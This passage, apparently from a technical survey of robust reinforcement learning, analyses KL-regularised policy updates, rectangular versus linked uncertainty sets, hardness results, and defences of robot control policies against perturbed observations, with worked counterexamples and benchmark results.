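As the previous section showed, repeated KL updates add up the estimated action values, so errors that change sign partly cancel. With a constant α, k updates have the same effect as a single update from the first policy that uses the average of all k estimates and a penalty weight of α/k. This penalty weight shrinks as k grows, so the policy becomes nearly deterministic without relying on any single estimate.

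Suppose the planner in the one-step example gets new estimates of the worst-case values 0.2 and 0.3 each round, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. A planner who chooses the action with the higher current estimate picks A in 24% of rounds, however long the process continues. With KL updates from an even policy, the probability of favouring A after 25 rounds is about 0.0002, because averaging the estimates reduces the standard deviation of the errors by a factor of five.

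Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) analyse this effect in *Leverage the Average*, for approximate value iteration with one model. They prove a performance bound that grows linearly with the horizon 1/(1 − γ), whereas the usual bounds grow with its square. With γ = 0.99, their bound multiplies an error by a factor of order 100 instead of 10,000.

The sum over rounds for one known model partly explains this. Suppose that in each round the action values satisfy their one-step relation only up to an error. Following π* and adding over rounds weights the error at each state and action by π*'s discounted visits there. These weights are the same in every round and total 1/(1 − γ), so only the errors averaged over rounds matter, multiplied by at most 1/(1 − γ). This covers errors that make π* look worse than it is, but errors that overstate the current policy's value need a separate argument.

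With an adversary, the weights change along with the worst model, so this reasoning fails at the same point as the proof of the 1/k rate. Taking a minimum over noisy estimates also creates a bias, which averaging cannot remove. If an action has the same true value under five models, and the planner's estimates of that value have independent normal errors, the lowest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low. This bias recurs in every round and most heavily penalises the actions with the noisiest estimates.

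Another drawback of averaging is that the policy responds slowly when the estimates change. If an action looks worse by 0.5 for 20 rounds because the policy handles the later steps badly, and then looks better by 0.1, it takes 100 more rounds to recover its original odds. *Geometric Value Iteration* (Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara, 2021) lets the KL weight α change between rounds, which replaces the plain average with one that weights each round's estimate in proportion to 1/α_i. A planner can then raise α when errors are large and lower it as the estimates improve. If α rises too fast, as in the doubling example, the later estimates get almost no weight and the policy stops short of the optimum.

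## How the guarantee fails when the adversary's choices are linked

One unknown fact often affects several actions at once, as a slippery floor affects every movement a robot can make. In the one-step example, suppose a single model governs both actions. The worst case for a policy that plays B with probability q is then the smaller of 1 − 0.7q and 0.2 + 0.6q. If the planner still uses the rectangular update, which takes the worst case for each action separately, the true worst case gets worse.

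### A rising estimate and a falling return

This is the earlier run with α = 0.1, with the true worst case added.

| Round | Probability of B | Planner's estimate | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.273 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.288 | 0.383 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.295 | 0.333 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The estimate rises in every round, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem applies to the larger, rectangular set, which also lets the adversary combine model 2 for A with model 1 for B. The minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the estimate in every row is a valid lower bound on the true worst case. However, the true worst case can still fall while this bound rises.

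A heavier penalty delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. With α = 1, the policy moves slowly enough to pass close to the best hedge, and the true worst-case value rises to 0.564 after five updates before falling towards 0.3. The planner's estimate keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect this peak. If the list of models is short, the planner can evaluate each new policy under every model and keep the one with the best worst-case value so far.

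### Holding the worst model fixed

Another shortcut is to find the worst model for the current policy and use that model's action values in the KL update. The worst model for the even policy is model 2, where B earns 0.6 more than A. With α = 0.2, the update multiplies the odds of B by e³, or about 20, so the policy plays B 95% of the time. Model 1 is now the worst, and the worst case has fallen from 0.5 to 0.333.

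Repeating the update does not fix this. The log-odds of B rise by 3 when model 2 is the worst and fall by 3.5 when model 1 is, so they never settle. They return to zero after 13 updates, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle, the worst case ranges from 0.228 to 0.564 and averages 0.376, well below the 0.5 the even policy had at the start.

Maximising the full max–min surrogate with the same α and starting policy reaches 0.569 in one update. The surrogate takes the minimum over both models for the new policy, so it accounts for the adversary's switch to model 1.

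When the worst model is held fixed, a heavier penalty makes the cycle smaller. Let J* be the best worst-case return, π* a policy that attains it, and R the largest difference between two actions' payoffs under any one model. For a single decision, the average of J over the first k rounds is at least

J* − α KL(π*‖π_0)/k − R²/(8α).

*Proof.* Let r_i be the payoffs under the worst model for π_i. The update gives α log(π_{i+1}/π_i) = r_i − (soft maximum of r_i under π_i). The average of r_i under π* is at least J*, and its average under π_i is J(π_i). By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma), the soft maximum exceeds the average under π_i by at most R²/(8α). Averaging the update under π* therefore gives a left side of at least J* − J(π_i) − R²/(8α). Over k rounds the logarithms add up to at most α KL(π*‖π_0). ∎

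In the example, R is 0.7, so the last term is 0.306 for α = 0.2 and 0.012 for α = 5. With α = 5, the worst case stays above 0.549 once the policy has reached the hedge. The full surrogate improves J at any α, but this shortcut needs a large penalty just to stay close to the best policy.

### Cycling in two-player games

The same failure has been known in game theory since the 1970s. In his lecture notes, Grand-Clément relates robust MDPs to stochastic games, in which two players' actions jointly determine the rewards and the next state. A rectangular set corresponds to a game with turns, where the adversary sees the planner's action before choosing the next-state distribution. A convex state-rectangular set corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves. Randomising can help a great deal when both players move at once, as in rock-paper-scissors, but it doesn't help against an opponent who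 sees the action first.

In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a fast form of policy iteration for such games, now often called naive policy iteration. It computes the value of the current pair of policies, finds both players' equilibrium choices given that value, and repeats. Van der Wal showed in 1978 that this method does not always converge.

*Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) works through a one-state case. In the table, v is the value of continuing the game. The planner tries to maximise the value and the adversary tries to minimise it.

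| | Adversary plays 1 | Adversary plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner plays 1 | −3 + 0.75v | −2 + 0.75v |
| Planner plays 2 | −6 + 0.25v | −1 + 0.75v |

If both players always play 1, the value is −12. With v = −12, the entries become −12 and −11 in the first row and −9 and −10 in the second, so the equilibrium is for both to play 2. If both always play 2, the value is −4. With v = −4, the entries become −6 and −5 in the first row and −7 and −4 in the second, so the equilibrium is for both to play 1 again. The computed value therefore alternates between −12 and −4 forever. The true value is −8, which the planner secures by always playing 2.

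The evaluation is wrong because its value of −4 assumes that the adversary keeps playing 2 against a planner who always plays 2. The adversary could lower the value to −8 by switching to 1. Robust policy iteration computes the adversary's best response to each new policy, so it finds −8 and stops.

Several repairs exist. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) mentions a 2021 method by Bertsekas that converges but needs more storage, and introduces a version that converges exponentially fast for every discounted zero-sum game. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) calls the original algorithm very effective when it converges, but unreliable because it is hard to know when it will.

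### Updates for state-rectangular sets

When one choice of model covers all the actions in a state, the update is still π ∝ μ exp(Q/α), but the action values must all come from the single worst model in Mai and Jaillet's operator. In the example with α = 0.2 and an even reference, A is worth 0.511 and B 0.605 under the worst blend. Dividing the difference by α and exponentiating gives odds of 8 to 5 in favour of B, exactly the odds of the hedge. In the next round, both actions are worth 0.569 under the worst blend, so the policy does not change.

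Neither model 1 nor model 2 alone leads to the hedge, so the planner cannot look only at the extreme models. However, Grand-Clément proves that some optimal policy randomises over at most d + 1 actions in each state, where d is the dimension of the set of models for that state. Blends of two models form a line, so d = 1 and two actions are enough, however many are available.

With the joint update, the policies still converge to an optimal robust policy if the set of models is compact, convex and state-rectangular, α is constant, and the first policy has full support. As before, V_i is the robust value of π_i, and W_i is the best surrogate value when π_i is the reference. G_i now contains the action values under the worst joint model.

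*Proof.* By Mai and Jaillet's result, the new policy maximises the surrogate from every state. Hence V_i ≤ W_i ≤ V_{i+1} in every state, and both sequences converge to the same limit V∞. Fix a state s and any distribution x over its actions. Let F_i(x) be the worst-case value of playing x for one step and then collecting W_i. The worst joint model is one of the adversary's options, so F_i(x) is at most the average of G_i(s, ·) under x. By the update,

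F_i(x) − W_i(s) ≤ α Σ_a x(a) log( π_{i+1}(a | s)/π_i(a | s) ).

Over all rounds the right side adds up to no more than α log(1/π0_min), where π0_min is now the smallest probability in the first policy. The left side converges, so its limit cannot be positive. No mixture x therefore does better than V∞(s) for one step. In the other direction, W_i(s) never exceeds the largest F_i(x), because the KL charge is never negative. V∞ therefore satisfies the robust optimality equation for state-rectangular sets, which has only one solution. ∎

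Each round requires a convex minimisation over joint models in every state. Less is known about methods that only take gradient steps against the current worst model. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) list as an open problem whether these methods converge to a global optimum on state-rectangular sets, though they conjecture a property that would imply convergence.

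### Links between states

When the adversary's choices are linked across states, even the exact surrogate can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the planner can stay or go in each of two states, X and Y, and the same model, one of two possible, holds in both. The numbers are final payoffs.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First state reached | X | Y |
| Stay or go at X | 0.5, or move to Y | 0 or 1 |
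| Stay or go at Y | 0 or 1 | 0.5, or move to X |

Always going earns 1 under both models, and always staying earns 0.5. If the policy goes with probability x at X and y at Y, it earns 0.5(1 − x) + xy under model 1 and 0.5(1 − y) + xy under model 2. When both probabilities are below 0.5 and at least one is positive, the worst case is below 0.5. Always staying therefore has a better worst case than every policy near it, although always going earns twice as much.

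With only model 1, the planner could escape by first switching to "go" at Y, which does no harm while the policy never leaves X, and then switching at X. Under model 2, the first switch does harm because the planner arrives at Y.

A policy that goes 10% of the time in both states has a worst case of 0.46. If we start from this policy and apply the exact KL surrogate with α = 1, ignoring discounting, neither probability ever rises above 0.1, because while both probabilities in the reference policy are at most 0.1, raising either above 0.1 gives a surrogate value below 0.46. J therefore never falls, but it also never exceeds 0.5. With α = 0.1, the surrogate value of always going is 0.539, so a single update raises J to at least 0.539. Monotone improvement holds in both cases, but whether J gets above 0.5 depends on α. Lin and colleagues state their convergence theorem without requiring a rectangular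 set, and this example shows that the theorem needs some such condition.

### How hard linked problems are

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard for general sets, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, in which the states are the n vertices of a graph. The planner has no choices and earns 1 on each visit to the starting vertex. The adversary picks transition probabilities along the edges. The probabilities into each state, like those out of it, must add up to 1, which links the adversary's choices across states.

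The adversary wants to delay each return to the start. The average return time is at most n, so the planner's discounted return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can hold it to that value only if some route visits each of the n vertices once before coming back. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete.

A finite list of models removes this difficulty, because the planner can evaluate a policy by solving one linear system per model. But Kitamura and colleagues prove that even with a finite list, finding a policy within ε of the best is NP-hard for any ε below 0.5γ³/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 3.6, while total costs range from 0 to 10, so even a rough approximation can be intractable. They point out that the 2013 result concerned evaluation and left policy optimisation open.

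Finding the policy with the lowest worst-case cost is computationally hard even with only two models if the planner cannot randomise. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves this by reduction from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the planner's action adds the next number to the cost under one of the two models. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two sums, and it can be as low as half the total only if an equal split exists. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves this particular problem because it makes the two expected sums equal. However, the same paper shows that a search over randomised policies can get stuck at suboptimal local solutions.

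Kitamura and colleagues give an example of such a trap with three states and two models. They study projected subgradient descent, which is the double-loop policy-gradient method from the previous section with an exact search for the worst model. If the method starts at a policy with a robust cost of 0.505 and uses a small enough step size η, no action probability ever moves by more than 3η, even though another policy has a robust cost of 0.1.

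This refutes the claim in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* that such methods reach a global optimum on every compact set. The paper's guarantee therefore needs extra conditions on the set.

### What algorithms can still guarantee

Links are harmless when a single model is worst for every state and action at once. In an *r-rectangular* set, every next-state distribution is a weighted average of r shared distributions, with known weights. The adversary chooses each shared distribution separately, but changing one can affect many states. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the adversary does best by making each shared distribution favour low-value next states, whichever state the planner is in. Separate minimisations then all select the same model, so the rectangular operator gives the true worst case, and the results on monotone improvement and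 convergence still hold. This is consistent with Grand-Clément's theorem that dynamic programming requires state-rectangularity, because the theorem also allows rewards to depend on the next state, which can create conflicts. In the one-step example, no single model is worst for both A and B, because moving from model 1 to model 2 hurts A and helps B.

Kitamura and colleagues give two more general conditions. Gradient steps reach a near-optimal policy if every policy has a unique worst transition model, or if one of its worst models makes every action at least as costly as its other worst models do. Every state must also have a positive starting probability. The number of updates grows as 1/ε⁴, and the bound contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, or 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9. The theorem therefore guarantees that gradient steps don't get stuck at a poor policy, but it does not predict a practical running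 time.

A strong enough penalty on the adversary can make the worst model unique. Kitamura and colleagues show this for a convex linked set when the penalty is proportional to the squared distance from the nominal model. The planner then solves a softened problem, as it does with a KL penalty on the transition model, so the guarantee for the original problem is weaker.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) cites policy-gradient methods that compute a policy's exact worst case on linked sets but require significant computation. The paper instead lets the planner learn. If the true model never changes and only the long-run average reward matters, any learning algorithm whose total shortfall grows more slowly than time is robustly optimal, because its average shortfall goes to zero under every model in the set. This result doesn't carry over to discounted problems, where losses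 during learning permanently reduce the total reward.

### The case for rectangular sets

Rectangular sets are still useful because they make planning tractable and give a valid guarantee. If the true model belongs to a linked set, it also belongs to the rectangular set formed by all combinations of the linked set's individual choices. If the planner builds the set from data so that it contains the true model with 95% probability, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability.

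Rectangularity can also be an accurate assumption. When the planner estimates each transition distribution from separate samples, the errors are independent, so no known link rules out any combination of errors. And if the true model can change at every step in response to the current state, links between states offer no protection, because only the current state's transitions matter at each step.

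Grand-Clément proves that, among compact convex sets, only state-rectangular ones always have a policy that is best from every starting distribution. With other sets, the best action in a state can depend on the starting distribution. In one of his examples, the planner should always play the first action when it is certain to start in a particular state, but only half the time when it is equally likely to start in that state or another.

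The harm from the extra caution depends on the problem. In the example with X and Y, a rectangular adversary can make staying worth 0 and can keep a planner who chooses to go moving back and forth between the two states forever. Every policy then has a guaranteed return of 0, so the rectangular analysis gives no reason to prefer the policy that earns 1 under both models. A set of whole learned models, such as the ensemble in Robust Regularized Policy Iteration, is linked in the same way, so choosing the worst member separately at each state and action can discard useful information.

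## KL penalties against perturbed observations

An adversary can also alter only what the planner observes, as a faulty sensor does, without changing the rewards or transitions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalised this problem as the *state-adversarial MDP* in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the planner some state ν(s) from a set B(s), such as all sensor readings within a small distance of the true one. The planner then samples its action from π(· | ν(s)), but the reward and the next state still depend on s.

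### Links on the planner's side

For a fixed policy, the worst case is easy to compute. The adversary solves an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the observations it can show, and the operator

(T_π v)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

is a γ-contraction by the same argument as before.

Finding a good policy is harder because the planner, unlike the adversary, cannot choose separately in each state. Its action probabilities for an observation apply in every true state that the adversary can disguise as that observation.

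Suppose the planner in the one-step example can observe which model holds, but an adversary can swap the two observations. If the planner plays A when it observes model 1 and B when it observes model 2, it earns 1.0 under model 1 and 0.8 under model 2 with accurate observations, but only 0.3 and 0.2 with swapped ones. Always playing A guarantees 1.0 under model 1 and 0.2 under model 2. Playing B with probability 0.615, whatever it observes, guarantees 0.569 under both. No policy has the best guarantee under both models, because guaranteeing 1.0 under model 1 requires never playing B, while guaranteeing 0.8 under model 2 requires always playing it.

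Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example with γ = 0.99. The ordinary optimal policy earns 100 from every state without an attack and 0 under attack, while choosing actions by a fair coin toss in every state earns 50 either way. Again, no policy is best from every starting state under attack. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that such a policy exists if the alterations never change which action is optimal.

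### The penalty

Zhang and colleagues therefore train the policy to react little to altered observations. They subtract from the usual objective a multiple of

Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ) ),

where the sum runs over the states visited in training. There is no separate reference policy here, because the penalty compares the policy's behaviour at two observations. There is no closed-form solution either, and the search for the worst alteration remains inside the penalty.

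In robot control, the policy often draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the observation and whose spread does not. The KL divergence is then half the square of the shift in the mean, with the shift measured in standard deviations. The divergence is smallest at the true state, ŝ = s, where its gradient is zero, so plain gradient ascent started there never moves. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search, which can still miss the worst perturbation, or compute an upper bound on the divergence over all of B(s), which can overestimate the worst case.

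The tests of the penalty used simulated robots and PPO, a standard training algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary policy's return from 3,168 to 733, while a penalised policy trained with the noisy search scored 1,403 under attack. On Humanoid, the ordinary policy scored 884 under attack and the penalised policy scored 6,074. The penalised policy also did better there without an attack. Training on attacked observations half the time worked very badly, with a worst return of 42 on Hopper.

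### From KL divergence to lost return

An attacked policy is simply another policy for the same MDP. Let π̃(· | s) = π(· | ν(s)) be the policy's behaviour under the worst adversary, and let D(s) be the total variation distance between π and π̃ in state s. In this section, J is the ordinary return under the one known transition model, and R is the largest absolute reward. Then

J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × E[D(s)],

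where the average is over the states that π visits without an attack, with discounted frequencies that add up to 1.

*Proof.* Apply Kakade and Langford's identity with π̃ as the old policy and π as the new one:

J(π) − J(π̃) = 1/(1 − γ) × E Σ_a [ π(a | s) − π̃(a | s) ] Q_π̃(s, a).

No action value exceeds R/(1 − γ) in size, and the absolute differences in probability add up to 2D(s). ∎

Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance in terms of the penalty, with D(s) ≤ √(KL/2). Because the square root is concave, the average distance is at most √(average KL/2). A small enough penalty therefore limits the loss from any permitted attack.

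Zhang and colleagues used the largest distance over all states and a constant of 2R[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced this constant to a missing factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the proof and corrected it to the one above. The original inequality is false, although at γ = 0.99 and R = 1 the correction only changes the constant from 19,802 to 20,000.

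As a counterexample, suppose that in state G, action a gives a reward of 1 and stays in G, while action b gives −1 and leads to state L, where every later reward is −1. The policy always plays a in G. In L, where actions make no difference, it plays b 10% of the time. The adversary shows the policy L whenever the true state is G. With γ = 0.5, the return from G falls from 2 to 1.27. This loss of 0.73 exceeds the bound of 0.60 given by the original constant, but not the 0.80 given by the corrected one. The original constant also appears in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025).

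The corrected bound is rarely informative. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is 20,000 times the average distance, so it exceeds 200 unless that distance is below 0.01. Guaranteeing this through Pinsker's inequality requires an average KL divergence below 0.0002. For a normal policy, an altered observation could then shift the mean action by only about 2% of a standard deviation.

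However, no smaller constant would be valid in general. In the example with G and L at γ = 0.99, an attack that makes the policy play b 0.1% of the time causes a loss of 18.2, and the bound is 20. An attack that makes it play b 10% of the time causes a loss of 183, and the bound is 2,000. The constant is this large because one wrong action can reduce the reward at every later step. If actions never affected the state, the loss would be at most 200 times the average distance. Most robots can recover from some mistakes but not all, so their worst-case loss falls between these two extremes.

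A tighter bound is weak evidence of a more robust policy. Pedley and colleagues prove that removing weights from a trained network never worsens a version of the bound computed from the sizes of its weights. They acknowledge that this version can be loose. Any improvement in it is uninformative while it exceeds the largest possible loss.

### A common form for three methods

Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for two other training methods. Radial trains the policy to do well even when attacks make its good actions less likely and its bad ones more likely. WocaR-RL favours actions with high worst-case values. In each case, the bound on the lost return is the method's training term plus a multiple of the average distance E[D]. Andam and colleagues give this as the reason adding the KL penalty to either method improves robustness.

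For Radial, the bound is

J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ −1/(1 − γ) × E_π̃[A_π] + 2γA_max/(1 − γ)² × E[D],

where A_π is the advantage under π and A_max is its largest absolute value. This is the trust-region bound with the attacked policy as the new policy. It can be much tighter than the bound based on R when advantages are small.

The bound for WocaR-RL is

J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ −1/(1 − γ) × E_π[A_π̃] + 4R/(1 − γ)² × E[D].

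By Kakade and Langford's identity, the advantage term equals −[J(π) − J(π̃)]. The inequality is therefore the basic bound doubled, with the lost return subtracted from both sides, so it adds no information. Literally minimising the advantage term would increase the lost return. In practice, WocaR-RL sensibly uses worst-case values from the previous policy to choose better actions, but this bound does not explain why that works.

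### Demanding monotone improvement

Andam and colleagues also turn robustness into a constraint. One version maximises the ordinary return J(π) subject to J(π̃) ≥ J(π̃_k), where π_k is the current policy, so that the worst-case return never falls. Checking this directly would require a new attack on every candidate, so they use a lower bound on the improvement:

C(π) = G(π) − c D_new − γc D_move, with c = 2A_max/(1 − γ)².

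All averages are over the states that π_k visits without an attack:

- G(π) is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of π's actions over the attacked current policy, and A_max is now the largest absolute value of that advantage.
- D_new is the distance between the new policy and its own attacked version.
- D_move is the distance between the new policy and the current one.

Any policy with C(π) ≥ 0 satisfies the original constraint. The moving-reference surrogate has the same purpose, and it exactly equals the current robust return when the policy does not change, so an acceptable update always exists. C lacks this property. Let D_now be the distance between the current policy and its attacked version. The attacked current policy has zero average advantage over itself, so G(π) is at most (1 − γ)c times the distance from π to it, which is at most D_move + D_now. Therefore

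C(π) ≤ c [ (1 − γ)D_now − D_new − (2γ − 1)D_move ].

At the current policy, D_move is zero and D_new equals D_now, so C is at most −γcD_now. C is therefore negative whenever the attack changes the policy's behaviour in states it visits, even though keeping the current policy satisfies the original constraint.

With γ = 0.99, an acceptable update must satisfy D_new + 0.98 D_move ≤ 0.01 D_now. The policy has to lose at least 99% of its sensitivity to attack while barely changing. This is possible only if the planner rarely sees the harmful observations without an attack, because changes to the policy on those observations do not count towards D_move.

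Otherwise, the constraint can exclude every policy. Suppose the planner repeats the one-step example with a fresh random model each time, playing B 20% of the time when it observes model 1 and 80% when it observes model 2. D_now is 0.6, so D_new can be at most 0.006. Reaching 0.006 means changing the two probabilities by at least 0.297 on average, but the constraint limits the change to about 0.006, so no policy satisfies it. That rules out always playing A, which would raise the average worst-case payoff from 0.38 to 0.60 per step. Even if attacks have no effect on the current policy, the constraint excludes any change to its behaviour in the states it visits.

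In practice, Andam and colleagues drop the D_move term and rely on PPO to keep updates small. This doesn't change C at the current policy, where D_move is zero, so C is still negative there. They calculate that, without the term, the worst-case return can fall by up to γcD_move in one update. With A_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and D_move = 0.01, this bound is 198, so monotone improvement is no longer guaranteed.

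They enforce the constraint through a weight that rises while C is negative, up to a maximum chosen by search. If C stays negative, the weight stays at its maximum and the method acts as an ordinary fixed-weight penalty. This probably explains how training can proceed when the constraint is so hard to satisfy.

RaC-Mono is the version with the monotone constraint. Two other versions instead limit the gap between ordinary and worst-case return to a fraction of the current return. RaC-SA estimates this gap with the distance bound, and RaC-Radial uses the Radial bound.

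### Results against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps on three simulated robots. They attacked each method on each robot with 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier work. Some attackers learn which actions are harmful and alter observations to provoke them, while others learn the alterations directly. The table gives the return against the strongest attacker, with each attacker scored over 1,000 episodes.

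| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial with KL penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with KL penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

Adding the KL penalty improved Radial and WocaR-RL on all three robots, often greatly. This is much better evidence for combining the methods than the bounds are. The case for the constrained versions is weaker, because none of them is best on all three robots. RaC-Radial is best on Hopper and Walker2d but does worse than plain Radial on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, it leads WocaR-RL with the KL penalty by only 200, and its returns have a standard deviation of 1,333. The reported policies were also selected from several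 candidates for doing best under attack, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

The constrained versions still need tuning. RaC-Radial's return on HalfCheetah against one family of attackers was 888 with a permitted gap of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%.

The large number of attackers matters because the best attack settings differ between policies. In a companion paper, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou ran 432 settings of one attack against six defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5% for each defence. Testing with a few fixed settings can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is. They also introduce Advis, which estimates the return under attack by reweighting trajectories recorded without an attack. Its worst return on Hopper was 1,569, above every method in the table, but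 it did worse than the best of them on HalfCheetah (4,111) and Walker2d (2,155).

These results don't show whether worst-case return rose steadily during training. The training curves for the constrained methods plot returns during training, not returns under the strongest attack, and the table covers only finished policies. Andam and colleagues suggest that RaC-Mono's mixed results may mean monotone improvement is not a strong enough goal by itself. But their training did not enforce monotone improvement, so the results can't settle that question. Testing it would require attacking a series of policies saved during training, and the full set of attacks on one method and one robot already takes about 1,382 CPU-hours.

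## What neural-network implementations change, and what the experiments show

The convergence proofs assume finitely many states and actions, exact values and exact maximisation. A simulated robot has continuous states and actions, so Lin and colleagues approximate every step of Robust Regularized Policy Iteration (RRPI) with neural networks and samples.

### The algorithm against the theorems

RRPI first trains several networks on the recorded data, each predicting a normal distribution over the next state and reward. It then repeats three steps: update a network Q that estimates action values, update the policy network π, and update the reference policy μ together with a second copy of Q used for targets.

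| What the code does | What the theorems assume | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst learned model at each state and action | A compact rectangular set | Both theorems apply to the learned models, but not necessarily to the real system |
| Fits Q to targets at sampled states and actions | An exact update everywhere | Can break contraction |
| Caps Q at 1/(1 − γ) | No cap | Harmless if no reward exceeds 1 |
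| Estimates averages from samples | Exact averages | Adds error |
| Takes a few gradient steps before moving μ | A real gain in the surrogate each round | Can break improvement |
| Fits π by minimising KL(target‖policy) | π equal to the target | Can break improvement |

The code picks the worst learned model separately at every state and action, so the set of models is rectangular, as the theorems require. But the true dynamics are never exactly in the set, because the benchmark's simulators are deterministic and every learned model predicts some spread. The networks are also trained on the same data. If they all have the same error, their predictions match, and the adversary has no better or worse model to choose from.

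**Fitting Q.** The exact update shrinks the largest error in any state, but a least-squares fit can enlarge it. In a standard example, the value function is restricted to w in state 1 and 2w in state 2. Both states lead to state 2 and every reward is 0, so the true values are 0. The Bellman update gives both states the target 2γw, and the least-squares fit changes w to 1.2γw. With γ = 0.99, each round multiplies w by about 1.19, so the values grow without limit. Flexible networks are less likely to diverge, but the contraction theorem no longer guarantees that they won't.

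Mankowitz and colleagues prove that if every fit stays within ε of the exact update in every state, the final policy loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² once the effect of the starting guess has disappeared. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 198, which is too loose to be useful when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because returns then cannot exceed 100.

Lin and colleagues found that capping Q prevents overestimates early in training. Capping two Q estimates never moves them further apart, so the exact update is still a contraction. If no reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a discounted return above 1/(1 − γ), so a cap at that value leaves the fixed point unchanged. In the two-state example, the cap would stop the values from growing, but they would end at 59 and 100 instead of 0.

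The cap distorts the problem when rewards are larger. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), trained policies for the walking robot Walker2d earned about 3,300 in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, earning 3 per step has a discounted value of about 300, so a cap of 100 would make all good actions look equally good. RRPI therefore needs rescaled rewards on such tasks, but Lin and colleagues do not report a scale.

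**Sampling.** To estimate the soft maximum α log E_μ exp(Q/α), the code draws actions from π and weights each one by μ(a)/π(a). Lin and colleagues write that this adds no approximation bias. That is true of the average inside the logarithm but not of the logarithm itself. With a single sampled action, the estimate is

Q(a) − α log( π(a)/μ(a) ),

and its average is E_π[Q] − α KL(π‖μ), the penalised value of the current policy instead of the best one. More samples raise the estimate towards the soft maximum. In the one-step example with a rectangular set, α = 0.1 and even policies, the estimate averages 0.250 with one sample and 0.256 with two, compared with an exact value of 0.262.

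Sampled targets are therefore too low on average. The bias vanishes when π is already the KL-regularised optimum, because every action then gives the same estimate. For any fixed draw of samples, adding a constant to Q adds the same constant to the estimate, so the update still contracts.

The improvement theorem requires a gain in the surrogate each round, but the algorithm does not check for one. Lin and colleagues also do not say how quickly the reference policy μ moves. Guo and colleagues, whose algorithm has nearly the same structure, take one gradient step per round and move the weights of μ a hundred-thousandth of the way towards those of π. At that rate, closing half the gap takes about 69,000 steps. When μ lags behind, a surrogate value above J(μ) shows that the new policy is better than μ, but not that it is better than the previous policy.

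**Fitting the policy.** Any policy's penalised value falls short of the soft maximum by α KL(policy‖target), so minimising that divergence over a restricted family of policies maximises the penalised value. For a single decision with exact values, the resulting policy would be no worse than the current one. RRPI instead minimises KL(target‖policy), which is easier to estimate from samples but lacks this guarantee.

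Suppose a robot must steer around an obstacle. An action above 0.5 passes on the right and earns 0.8, one below −0.5 passes on the left and earns 1, and anything in between hits the obstacle and earns 0. The current policy is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6, and earns 0.644 on average. With α = 0.05, the target policy goes left 30% of the time and right 70%, and earns 0.860. The normal distribution that minimises KL(target‖policy) has the target's mean and variance, so it puts much of its probability on the obstacle and earns 0.564, less than the current policy. A larger α makes such a drop less likely, because the target then stays close to the current policy and KL(target‖policy) and KL(policy‖target) are nearly equal.

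### How closely deep trust-region methods follow their theory

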